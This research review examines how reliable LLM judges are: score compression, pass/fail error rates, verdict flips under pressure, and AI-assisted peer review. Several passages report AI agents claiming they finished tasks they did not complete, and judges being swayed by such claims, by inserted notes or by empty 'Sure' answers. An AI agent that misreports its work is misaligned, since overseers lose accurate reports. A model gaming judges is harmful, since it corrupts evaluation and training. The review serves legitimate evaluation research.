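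The typed decision models allow a closer look at near ties because they give a probability for each verdict before the push. In all tests except emotional tone and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. Pushing every verdict equally hard would still produce a large gap in flip rates, because overturning a 90% verdict takes a shift of 2.2 in log-odds, while overturning a 60% verdict takes 0.4. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts.

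### Two strong answers or two weak ones

CALM compares better and worse answers within a pair, so it doesn't show whether a near tie between two excellent answers is harder to judge than one between two poor answers. In the simple pairwise model, both are equally hard because only the gap in quality matters. Real judges could depart from this model. Two excellent answers may both satisfy every criterion the judge can check, which leaves only style to separate them. Two poor answers may fail in different ways, so the judge has to decide whether a factual error is worse than an incomplete answer.

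A fair test of whether overall quality matters would compare pairs with the same human-rated gap at different quality levels. Brocai and Becker could do this with their essays, for instance by comparing pairs marked 1 and 2 with pairs marked 5 and 6, but they report results only by gap. They do point out that uniformly strong answers and uniformly weak ones both have small gaps, so much of the difficulty of comparing strong answers may come from their similarity.

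*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows how hard it can be to compare strong answers, although it has no weak pairs for contrast. Its two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the noise is roughly normal, a judge that scores each answer once would put a pair with a gap of 0.19 in the wrong order about 41% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.36 about 34% of the time.

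LLM judges can also be less consistent when they choose among more than two answers. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order in 76% of cases with two answers and 68% with three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share fell from 70% to 34%. Part of the fall is expected, because the judge has to pick the same winner in three orders instead of two.

This matters for training, where a developer may generate many answers to the same question and reward those with the highest scores. The top-scoring answer is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the judge has overrated. If quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average score that comes from error is:

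error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose a judge scores 16 answers, and the answers' true quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The top score will be about 2.5 points above average, half of it from quality and half from error. If training makes the answers more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the top score will be only about 2 points above average, and 80% of that will be error. Picking the top answer then gains only 0.4 points of real quality instead of 1.25, even though the judge's errors are no larger than before.

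The same calculation applies to 16 equally similar weak answers, so it doesn't show that judges are worse at judging strong work. But a developer who keeps rewarding the best answers will usually end up comparing strong ones. Scoring each answer several times would reduce random error but wouldn't remove a consistent preference for a certain tone or length.

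## Score compression measured against human ratings

A judge that picks the better of two answers only has to get their order right, but one that scores them also has to use the scale as people do. Compressing the scale changes how much a push of a given size matters and how many scores lie near a pass mark.

### School essays scored from 1 to 6

Rangel and Davalos provide the most detailed measurements, using 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The 18 models with downloadable weights received the official scoring guide and gave each essay a whole-number score. The models' scores averaged 4.00 for essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 for essays that people had scored 1.

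Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' ratings and 85% of the human ratings. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, and a 1 to only 8% of the 79 essays that people scored 1. Even Kimi-K2.6, whose average was within 0.01 points of the human average, compressed the scale.

Part of the gap comes from essay length. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the median model's scores correlated at 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. Some of the apparent compression could come from people over-rewarding length, since a longer essay isn't necessarily a better one.

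The strongest current models may do better. Rangel and Davalos also gave the first 50 essays to four Claude models and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as two human raters on the full dataset (0.745). The best of the 18 other models reached 0.604 on all 1,000 essays. But a sample of 50 should contain only about four essays that people scored 5 or 6, too few to show whether Fable uses the top of the scale.

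### What a push is worth on a compressed scale

As an illustration, a straight line through the two averages, 2.15 and 4.00, has a slope of (4.00 − 2.15)/(6 − 1) = 0.37. On this line, the models' score rises by 0.37 points for each extra point in the human rating.

| Human score | Essays out of 1,000 | Judge's score on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 267 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 372 | 2.89 |
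| 4 | 210 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 62 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.00 |

A push that raises the judge's score by 0.2 points has the same effect as an improvement of 0.2/0.37 = 0.54 points on the human scale.

This doesn't mean that compression makes a judge easier to push. If a push changes the judge's assessment of an essay before the judge assigns a score, compression shrinks the effect of the push along with other differences between essays. The conversion applies only to shifts measured in the judge's scores.

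Compression also changes which pass marks are risky. If a school applied a pass mark of 5 from the human scale to the judge's scores, almost nobody would pass, because a judge's score of 5 corresponds on the line to a human score of 8.7, which is above the top of the human scale. The judge would seem very hard to push, because a shift of 0.2 points would leave even the best essays well short of the mark.

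A pass mark of 3 has the opposite problem, because it sits where scores crowd together. The line predicts a score of 2.89 for the 372 essays that people scored 3, and 3.26 for the 210 that they scored 4. If every essay scored exactly what the line predicts, pushing scores up by 0.2 points would pass the whole lower group, and pushing them down by 0.3 would fail the whole upper group. Real scores scatter around the line, so fewer verdicts would change, but how robust the same judge looks could still depend on the pass mark.

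Score compression also weakens the argument that low-quality work is easier to push up because it has more headroom. The judge gives essays that people scored 6 an average of 4.00, which leaves them two points of room on the scale, although a judge that almost never gives a 5 may not use it.

### Language tests and clock drawings

Training a judge on human scores doesn't necessarily remove compression. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with extra training on 480 human-scored essays. The model scored 12,100 other essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and Gayed sorted the scores into the test's three bands:

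| Band from human raters | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 4.1% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| High | 0.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

The model put 60.1% of all essays in the medium band, compared with 54.3% for human raters. This is better evidence of compression than the direction of the model's errors, because with only three bands, nearly every error on an essay in the top or bottom band has to go towards the middle.

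Gayed's results also show that a small shift in scores can change many placements at a band boundary. Among essays that human raters placed in the low band, the model's scores averaged 0.21 points higher for writers with European first languages than for writers with East Asian ones. The model moved 52% of the first group up a band, compared with 34% of the second. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality within the band, so it isn't necessarily bias.

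Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found milder compression in a medical test where patients draw a clock and a low score can indicate cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 as a 1, and of the 100 that deserved a 5, it scored 60 as a 4.

Errors at the ends of this scale can also only go towards the middle, so Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the image model on 25.6%. The slope of GPT-5's scores against the human scores was only 0.05 lower than the image model's, so GPT-5 probably compressed its scores much less than the essay judges did.

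Zhang and colleagues' screening rule counts any score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 doesn't change the screening result. This conflicts with their claim that errors at the extremes matter most for screening. Overly harsh scoring near the cut-off affected the results far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so many good drawings at 3 or below that it correctly classified only 28% of the unimpaired ones, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

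### How much of it is noise in the human scores?

Human raters make mistakes too. On a scale of 1 to 6, an essay rated 6 may deserve a 5, but it can't deserve a 7. A second rating of that essay, from a person or a model, will therefore tend to be lower, and a second rating of an essay scored 1 will tend to be higher. This regression to the mean makes even a perfect judge's scores look compressed against human ratings.

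A rough calculation suggests that noise in the human ratings can't explain most of Rangel and Davalos's result. If the agreement of 0.745 between human raters is treated as a correlation, a second person would give the essays scored 6 an average of about 5.2, and those scored 1 an average of about 1.5. The models' averages were 4.00 and 2.15. Noise would then account for about two-fifths of the gap between the human and model scores at each end, and for less if the published scores combine several ratings.

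Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for compression more directly. The study fixed its main hypotheses before collecting data, but its compression analysis was exploratory. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Each essay had only one human score, so regression to the mean inflates both figures.

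Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets, and two trained people had independently scored each essay. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score, then compared the judge with the second person. An error by the first person can put an essay in the wrong group but doesn't affect the second person's score. These errors therefore pull the judge's and the second person's averages towards the middle together, and can't create a difference between them.

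In two of the four sets, all 11 judges still compressed the scale. In the third, compression disappeared. In the fourth, which contained long narratives, it reversed, and the judges became more generous relative to human raters as quality rose. Compression therefore occurs with some kinds of writing, but a school can't assume that it will occur with its own essays.

Severity had larger effects at a pass mark. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. In one English set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, measured against the second human rater's scores, the median judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays and the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

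A severe judge also changes which essays are borderline. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average, so people might give about 750 to an essay it scores near 600. Pushing such a judge would mostly flip verdicts on good essays, even if the judge were no easier to push on good essays than on bad ones.

### What else could cause compression?

The slope of a judge's scores against human ones has two parts:

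slope = correlation × (spread of the judge's scores / spread of the human scores)

For Rangel and Davalos's median model, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.53, and the model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human ones. Multiplying the two gives a slope of 0.33, close to the 0.37 in the illustration. If the model spread its scores as widely as the human raters did but ranked the essays as it does now, the slope would rise only to about 0.53. Widening the range therefore solves only part of the problem, because the model and the human raters also disagree about which essays are better.

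One cause of a narrow range of scores is a reasonable adjustment toward the average when evidence is limited. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate workers who had typed out text from 100 blurry images, spread over ten pages. They gave the model each worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers, 42.5%, and asked it to estimate the worker's overall percentage. Its rating rose by only 0.525 points for each percentage point on the page. A worker with 90% on that page got about 67, and one with 10% got about 25.

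These ratings are compressed but almost exactly right, because one page is weak evidence. A very good page probably involved some luck, so the best estimate of the worker's true result lies closer to the average. A judge that is unsure how good an essay is could also reduce its average error by rating it near the middle. But such ratings can be useless when the pass mark is high. On this task, even a perfect page would get only about 73, so nobody could reach a pass mark of 80, including a worker whose true result was 85.

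Training is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rate chatbot answers avoid extreme scores, and that models learn the same habit when developers train them on human preferences. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn this habit from ordinary text about people's performance, which is rarely very negative. Neither paper tests its suggestion.

The judge may also lack anchors, meaning examples of what each score looks like, or the scale may offer too few levels. The causes can operate together, but they predict different results:

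| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the human scores | Group the work by one person's score and compare the judge with a second person | Compression disappears |
| Caution under uncertainty | Give the judge better evidence about the same work | Scores spread out as the evidence improves |
| Training on human preferences | Score the same work with a model before and after this training | Scores spread less after the training |
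| Missing anchors | Add scored examples from every level | The judge uses the ends of the scale more, and correctly |
| Scale format | Change only the number of levels, then convert the scores to a common scale | The slope against human scores changes |

### Examples and fuller instructions

Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 five scored drawings for each level as anchors, 30 in all. With them, GPT-5 correctly gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one, up from 22%, but it correctly gave a 0 to only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. The lack of anchors seems to explain much of the score compression at the top of the scale but little of it at the bottom.

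GPT-5 also distinguished the bottom two scores better than the top two. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could recognise excellent drawings but avoided the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that human raters scored 4. However, it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that the raters scored 5. A judge that merely avoided 5s should still give more of them to the better drawings, so GPT-5 probably couldn't tell the two levels apart, or used different criteria from the raters. At the bottom of the scale, it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that the raters scored 0 and to only two that they scored 1, so it could tell those levels apart but needed stronger evidence than people did before giving a 0.

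They also removed the medical language from the instructions to test whether it was making GPT-5 cautious. Accuracy at the top of the scale fell from 22% to 5%, so the medical language had been helping.

Describing each score level in words can widen or narrow the spread of an LLM judge's scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared short instructions, which only named the qualities to score, with full descriptions of each level. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a single overall score, the descriptions raised the standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human 1.01. When it scored six separate qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary, the descriptions narrowed the spread on all six. For grammar, the standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for human raters. Long descriptions may help a model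 give one overall score but overload it when it has to give six.

Judging several pieces of work together can also help. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality, then rate them in a separate run. When they showed it five applications at once and told it to give each rating to a fifth of all applications, it nearly did. The same approach barely worked with the chief executives of large American companies. The model put only 0.8% of them in the bottom fifth. The model had written clear differences in quality into the applications, but there is no objective ranking of chief executives.

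### Wider scales and averaged scores

Judges leave most of a 0–100 scale unused, so it is less fine than it looks next to a 1–5 scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 chatbot answers in five formats. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33–37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75–99.6% of their scores were multiples of five.

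To measure how fine a scale really is, Gondara and colleagues calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same number of ties:

effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random answers get the same score)

For one judge, the probability of a tie was 0.143 on the 0–100 scale and 0.240 on the 1–5 scale. Dividing one by each probability gives 7.0 and 4.2 effective levels. Across the three judges and a second, similar measure, the 0–100 scale had 7–12 effective levels and the 1–5 scale had about 3–4. The 0–100 scale therefore gave two to three times the resolution, though it has about twenty times as many possible scores.

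Scales with more levels produced fewer ties. Two or more answers to the same question shared the top score for 40–47% of questions on the 0–100 scale, 60–66% on the 1–5 scale, and 77–78% with accept or reject. But fewer ties don't mean that the judge uses the ends of the scale correctly, and Gondara and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4's rather than with human ratings. They also found no detectable difference between the formats when they used one judge's scores to choose training data for other models.

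Clusters of scores at multiples of five could make some pass marks more sensitive than others. If many answers score exactly 70, raising the pass mark from 70 to 71 fails all of them, while raising it from 71 to 74 may change almost nothing. A small push could also leave most scores unchanged and move a few by a full five points.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. Agreement between the models and the students was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, on a measure that reaches 1 only if the scores are identical. The widest scale was no better than the narrowest, and the differences are small enough that the choice of scale probably isn't a major cause of compression.

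Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, keeps information that is lost when only one score is reported. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each option. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the usual method returns 4, while the average is 4.4. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average identified the answer people preferred more accurately than the most probable score did in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because it broke ties.

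In the same study, asking judges to write out their reasoning before scoring concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. These are older models, and the newest ones may behave differently.

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, can't restore the range by itself. The average equals 6 only if the judge puts all its probability on 6, and any probability on other scores pulls it towards the middle. But the average does preserve small differences between essays, which a later correction can stretch. Averaging several judges works the same way. Rangel and Davalos found that the median score of their three best models agreed with people no better than the best model did alone. After they used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the levels, agreement reached 0.621 for the average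 of three models, but only 0.538 for a single model's whole-number scores. With their full correction, which also used essay length, 71% of the essays that people scored 5 or 6 also received a 5 or 6, up from 9%.

### Tasks where judges and people agree

Judges can follow human ratings closely when the task is narrow. Li and colleagues averaged the six models' scores for each item, averaged the 12 people's scores, and compared the two on the 0–5 scale:

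| Task | Agreement | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| Quality of open-ended answers | 0.517 | 8.5% |

The high agreement on similarity and toxicity is good evidence that LLM judges don't always squeeze scores into the middle. Open-ended answers had the lowest agreement but also the smallest average difference (last column), about 0.4 points out of 5. This can happen if the answers were all of similar quality, because the agreement measure compares errors with the differences between items. Judges may therefore be no less accurate on open-ended answers in absolute terms, but their errors matter more when the items are close together, as they do in a comparison of near ties.

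### Human raters have the same habits

People also avoid the ends of a scale. In the company records that Rilke and Sliwka reviewed, managers using a five-point scale rarely gave the lowest two ratings, and the most common rating was the middle one or the one above it. GPT-5-mini's ratings of chief executives were similar, with about 60% at "meets expectations".

In the experiment with the blurry images, human raters gave about 10 more points out of 100 when they knew that the rating would decide the worker's bonus, but GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change. Gupta and colleagues' safety judges, however, mostly became more lenient when the instructions described consequences. One possible reason for the difference between the models is that GPT-5-mini had a number to work from, while the safety judges had to interpret a text.

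The human leniency was about the same for good and bad workers, which is consistent with an equal push for both. But with only 260 human ratings, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 20-point difference in leniency between the best and worst workers.

LLM judges differ in severity much more than trained human raters do. In Sunkavalli's four English essay sets, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe LLM judges differed by 15–33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a matched measure of spread.

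Raters who haven't trained together can also reach very different conclusions about the same student. Dagorn, Parkes and Prati, in *Teachers' leniency*, had more than 1,600 French teachers evaluate the same invented student transcripts to separate the teacher's leniency from the student's quality. A school may not notice a change of model as readily as a change of teacher. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the same Portuguese essays lost an average of 133 points out of 1,000.

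## Pass/fail judges and the failures they accept

A judge that returns only a pass or a fail can err by failing good work or by passing bad work. Severe judges mostly make the first error and lenient judges the second, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two errors.

### Two error rates behind one accuracy figure

The false fail rate is the share of good work that a judge fails, and the false pass rate is the share of bad work that it passes. Accuracy combines them in proportions that depend on the work:

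accuracy = share of good work × (1 − false fail rate) + share of bad work × (1 − false pass rate)

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents completed the task in 440 runs and failed in 579. The judges read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and saw the last five screenshots.

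Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy but made opposite errors:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| False fail rate | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| False pass rate | 7.8% | 26.0% |
| Successful runs it failed | about 119 of 440 | about 20 of 440 |
| Failed runs it passed | about 45 of 579 | about 151 of 579 |

If a developer used GPT-5.2 to select successful runs as training data, about 12% of the selected runs would be failures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26% would be. But GPT-5.2 would reject more than a quarter of the successful runs.

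The two accuracy figures match only because of the mix of successful and failed runs. With the same error rates, if 90% of the runs had been successful, GPT-5.2 would have been 75% accurate and Gemini 93%. If only 10% had been successful, the figures would have been 90% and 76%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good work and on bad work, doesn't depend on the mix. But the judges' scores on it are also close, at 82.6% and 84.8%, so it still doesn't show that they err in opposite directions.

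### Agents that stop before the task is done

Gemini's pattern is much more common. Of the 27 judges, 23 had a higher false pass rate (23% on average) than false fail rate (7%). The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was nearly balanced, at 11% and 9%. At the other extreme, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54% of the failed runs and failed almost none of the successful ones.

The judges make these errors without being pushed. In most cases, Brown and colleagues' false notes overturned correct passes more easily than correct fails, so a judge can be lenient by default and still be easier to push towards a fail than towards a pass.

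About two-thirds of the wrong verdicts in *OSReward* were passes for runs that stopped before completing the task. Sun and colleagues write that this was the leading error of every judge, accounting for at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, because false passes of every kind made up just over a quarter of its mistakes.

The researchers trace the leniency to the agent's own account of what it did. In many of these runs, the agent reported that it had finished, and the judges seem to have relied on that report. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. Showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge was rerun with some randomness.

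The text clearly drives the verdicts, but that doesn't prove that false claims of success cause the false passes. Some runs lasted 100 steps, and the text was the judges' only record of anything before the last five screenshots. Removing it made the judges less accurate, so on balance it helped. A direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

The judges' instructions already warned that the history might wrongly claim success, so a general warning isn't enough. An agent's account can also make judges stricter. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with restaurant recommendations, a detailed account of careful checking had this effect.

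### Leniency as a misplaced cut-off

Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 97,000 judgments that strong judges had agreed on. Its false pass rate fell from 40% to 14%, but its false fail rate rose from 1% to 13%. The log-odds of a pass fell by 1.4 for failed runs and by 2.6 for successful ones. Training therefore made the judge stricter on both kinds of run, with no sign that it got better at telling success from failure. Balanced accuracy still rose from 79% to 86%, because the original cut-off was too lenient.

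Untrained judges also differ in where they put the cut-off. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), five judges assessed 17 customer-support agents, each on 500 simulated conversations. The best agent, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8% of the time when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Google's Gemma 4 31B was, though pass rates alone can't show which judge is right.

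Converting the published pass rates to log-odds gives a gap between the judges GPT-5.5 and Gemma of 1.0 to 1.2 for 12 of the 17 agents, including the weakest and the best. For those agents, Gemma looks like a judge with a lower cut-off that applies equally to good and bad work. The other five agents, four of them from OpenAI, had larger gaps of up to 2.1. In percentage points, the gap seems to depend on the agent's quality, since it was under 3 points for the weakest agent and 26 for one of the better ones.

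### Sixty judges and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff made the judges' job easier by showing them the correct answer next to the one they were grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the graded answers, responding to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The study combined ten models, three levels of detail in the instructions and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judges. Their mean accuracy was 96.5%, and the least accurate judge reached 92.7%.

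The paper groups the items by how much the judges agreed. The numbers of false passes and false fails below are calculated from the published error counts and the paper's measure of leniency, which is the share of errors that are false passes.

| Agreement among the 60 judges | Items | Wrong verdicts | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 429 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 90%, but not unanimous | 124 | 263 | 77 | 186 |
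| Under 90% ("ambiguous") | 47 | 1,004 | 785 | 219 |

The 47 ambiguous items are 8% of the total but account for 91% of the false passes. The study's design guarantees much of this concentration, so it is not strong evidence that judges accept bad answers mainly when the case is close. When at least 90% of the judges agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, and they resolved only the ambiguous items by hand. A unanimous verdict therefore couldn't be counted as wrong, and at most 10% of the verdicts on a near-unanimous item could be.

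If all 60 judges had passed a plainly wrong answer, the study would have recorded 60 correct passes. This is perhaps unlikely when the judges can see the correct answer, but the study can't rule it out. The study is much better at showing how judges differ from one another.

On the near-unanimous items, the judges erred in opposite directions. All 27 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false passes, a leniency of 100%. All the errors from GPT-5.6 Terra (57), gpt-oss-120b (21) and GPT-5.5 (5) were false fails, a leniency of 0%. These percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because each model gave 744 verdicts on these items and most were correct. GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Gemini 96.4%.

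On the ambiguous items, false passes made up at least 60% of every model's errors, and 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have favoured the answers because they came from another Google model, but they had no answers from other companies' models for comparison.

More detailed instructions made the judges stricter. Leniency fell from 81% with the shortest instructions to 52% with the longest, mostly because false fails tripled, from about 76 to 226. False passes fell by only a quarter, from about 330 to 249. Most of the extra false fails were on near-unanimous items, where the majority verdict counted as correct.

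Some of the verdicts counted as mistakes may be correct. The longest instructions told judges to fail an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible, but the shortest instructions set no such standard. A judge that correctly applied the stricter rule could therefore end up in the minority and be marked wrong. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy or leniency.

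### Feedback on students' programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found LLM judges that passed nearly everything. Language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours checking the comments from six of the models that wrote feedback.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid, so missing most of them barely lowers accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, compared with 92% for a judge that accepted every comment. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the research group behind the paper, describes the judges' behavior as rubber-stamping.

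Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Compared with the judge in the example, its log-odds of a pass were 1.2 lower for invalid comments and 1.5 lower for valid ones, so it was mostly stricter overall, like the model that Sun and colleagues trained.

The judges' instructions may have made them more lenient. Jain and colleagues told the judges that the comments came from a teaching assistant, who would normally know better than the student. They also told the judges that the comments might be invalid, but they didn't test a version without the teaching assistant, so the size of any effect is unknown. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may catch more.

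### Near misses or plainly bad work?

Most failures that capable judges accept look like successes, but they aren't necessarily near misses. For example, an agent may say it saved a file and leave a screen that looks right, even though it saved nothing.

*OSReward* has good evidence about appearances. Sun and colleagues built a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly from those that had split the human annotators, and 198 of these were failures. The published error rates make it possible to work out how often each judge passed these failures and how often it passed the other 381:

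| Judge | Hard failures passed | Other failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98% | 30% |
| Average of all 27 judges | 59% | 5% |

Most judges rarely pass a failed run unless people also found it difficult. Only the weakest judges passed many of the other failed runs. But part of this pattern could come from how the researchers chose the subset. At least 91 of the 373 candidates hadn't split the annotators, and if some of those were included because judges had misjudged them, the comparison is partly circular.

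He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, warn that choosing items by disagreement can change the conclusions about a judge. They recommend grouping items by how far people agree, then comparing the judge with a person whose rating was held out. *OSReward* allows only a rough version of this. When three annotators split two to one, each of them sides with the majority two times in three on average. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 70% of the hard runs, so it may be about as good on them as one trained annotator. (The senior reviewers set the final labels by discussion, not by majority, so the comparison isn't exact.)

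The labels don't record how far these runs fell short, so an "incomplete" run could lack one click or most of the task. Some failures were near misses, because Sun and colleagues failed any run where the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer. But on the hard runs, judges were better at catching bad plans, which are visible in the agent's text, than misread screens and misplaced clicks. This suggests that what a judge can see matters at least as much as how badly the agent failed.

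The Singapore results are more worrying, because between 26% and 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures) got past all 14 judges. A fifth of the invalid comments referred to code that didn't exist in the student's program, an error anyone could check. Jain and colleagues don't say how many of these the judges missed. A judge that caught a quarter of the invalid comments could have caught all of these, so the results don't prove that plainly bad feedback got through.

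The best evidence directly comparing slightly wrong and very wrong work comes from an older paper, also called *Judging the Judges*. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) sorted a model's wrong answers to trivia questions by type of error. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Type of wrong answer | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama 3 70B |
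|---|---|---|---|
| Names something incorrect | Includes James I | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Includes too many names | Adds James I to the correct five | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Includes too few names | Lists only four monarchs | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Other | "I do not know" | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The judges rejected nearly all the answers that named the wrong person but passed most of those that were only vague. Many people would accept "Edward" here, so the vague answers fail only narrowly even by a human standard. This is the clearest sign in these studies that false passes become more common as bad work gets closer to the cut-off.

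The last row shows the opposite pattern, since "I do not know" is as wrong as an answer can be. But it covers only about 1% of the answers, so its percentages are based on perhaps ten cases. Thakur and colleagues also tested judges with a fake contestant that answered every question "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of these answers correct, even though they agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade the reference answer instead.

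These models are far behind today's, and a current judge would probably reject "Sure" as the name of a monarch. To test whether current judges still accept seriously incomplete work, researchers could take successful agent runs and undo the last step, the last few steps or most of the task, while keeping the agent's claim to have finished. The pass rate should fall quickly as more of the task is undone if judges accept only near misses, but it should stay high if the claim itself persuades them.

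## AI-assisted peer review near the acceptance line

Experiments can show how far a judge's verdict moves, but not whether the movement still matters once other people's judgments are considered. Peer review offers some evidence on this. At large machine-learning conferences, several reviewers score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Many reviewers now use a language model to help. A reviewer's use of ChatGPT doesn't change the paper's quality, so an AI-assisted review acts as a push on the conference's decision.

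### Two results from ICLR 2024

*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines 28,028 reviews of 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024, a conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 17.4% of the reviews. It also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT existed. After subtracting these false alarms, the researchers estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

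The score comparison covers 3,357 papers, each with at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones. For each paper, one human review served as a reference for quality, and the other human score was compared with the AI-assisted score. Because both scores are for the same paper, the difference can't come from AI users getting better papers. Holding out the reference review also avoids regression to the mean, as Sunkavalli's use of a second human rater did for essays.

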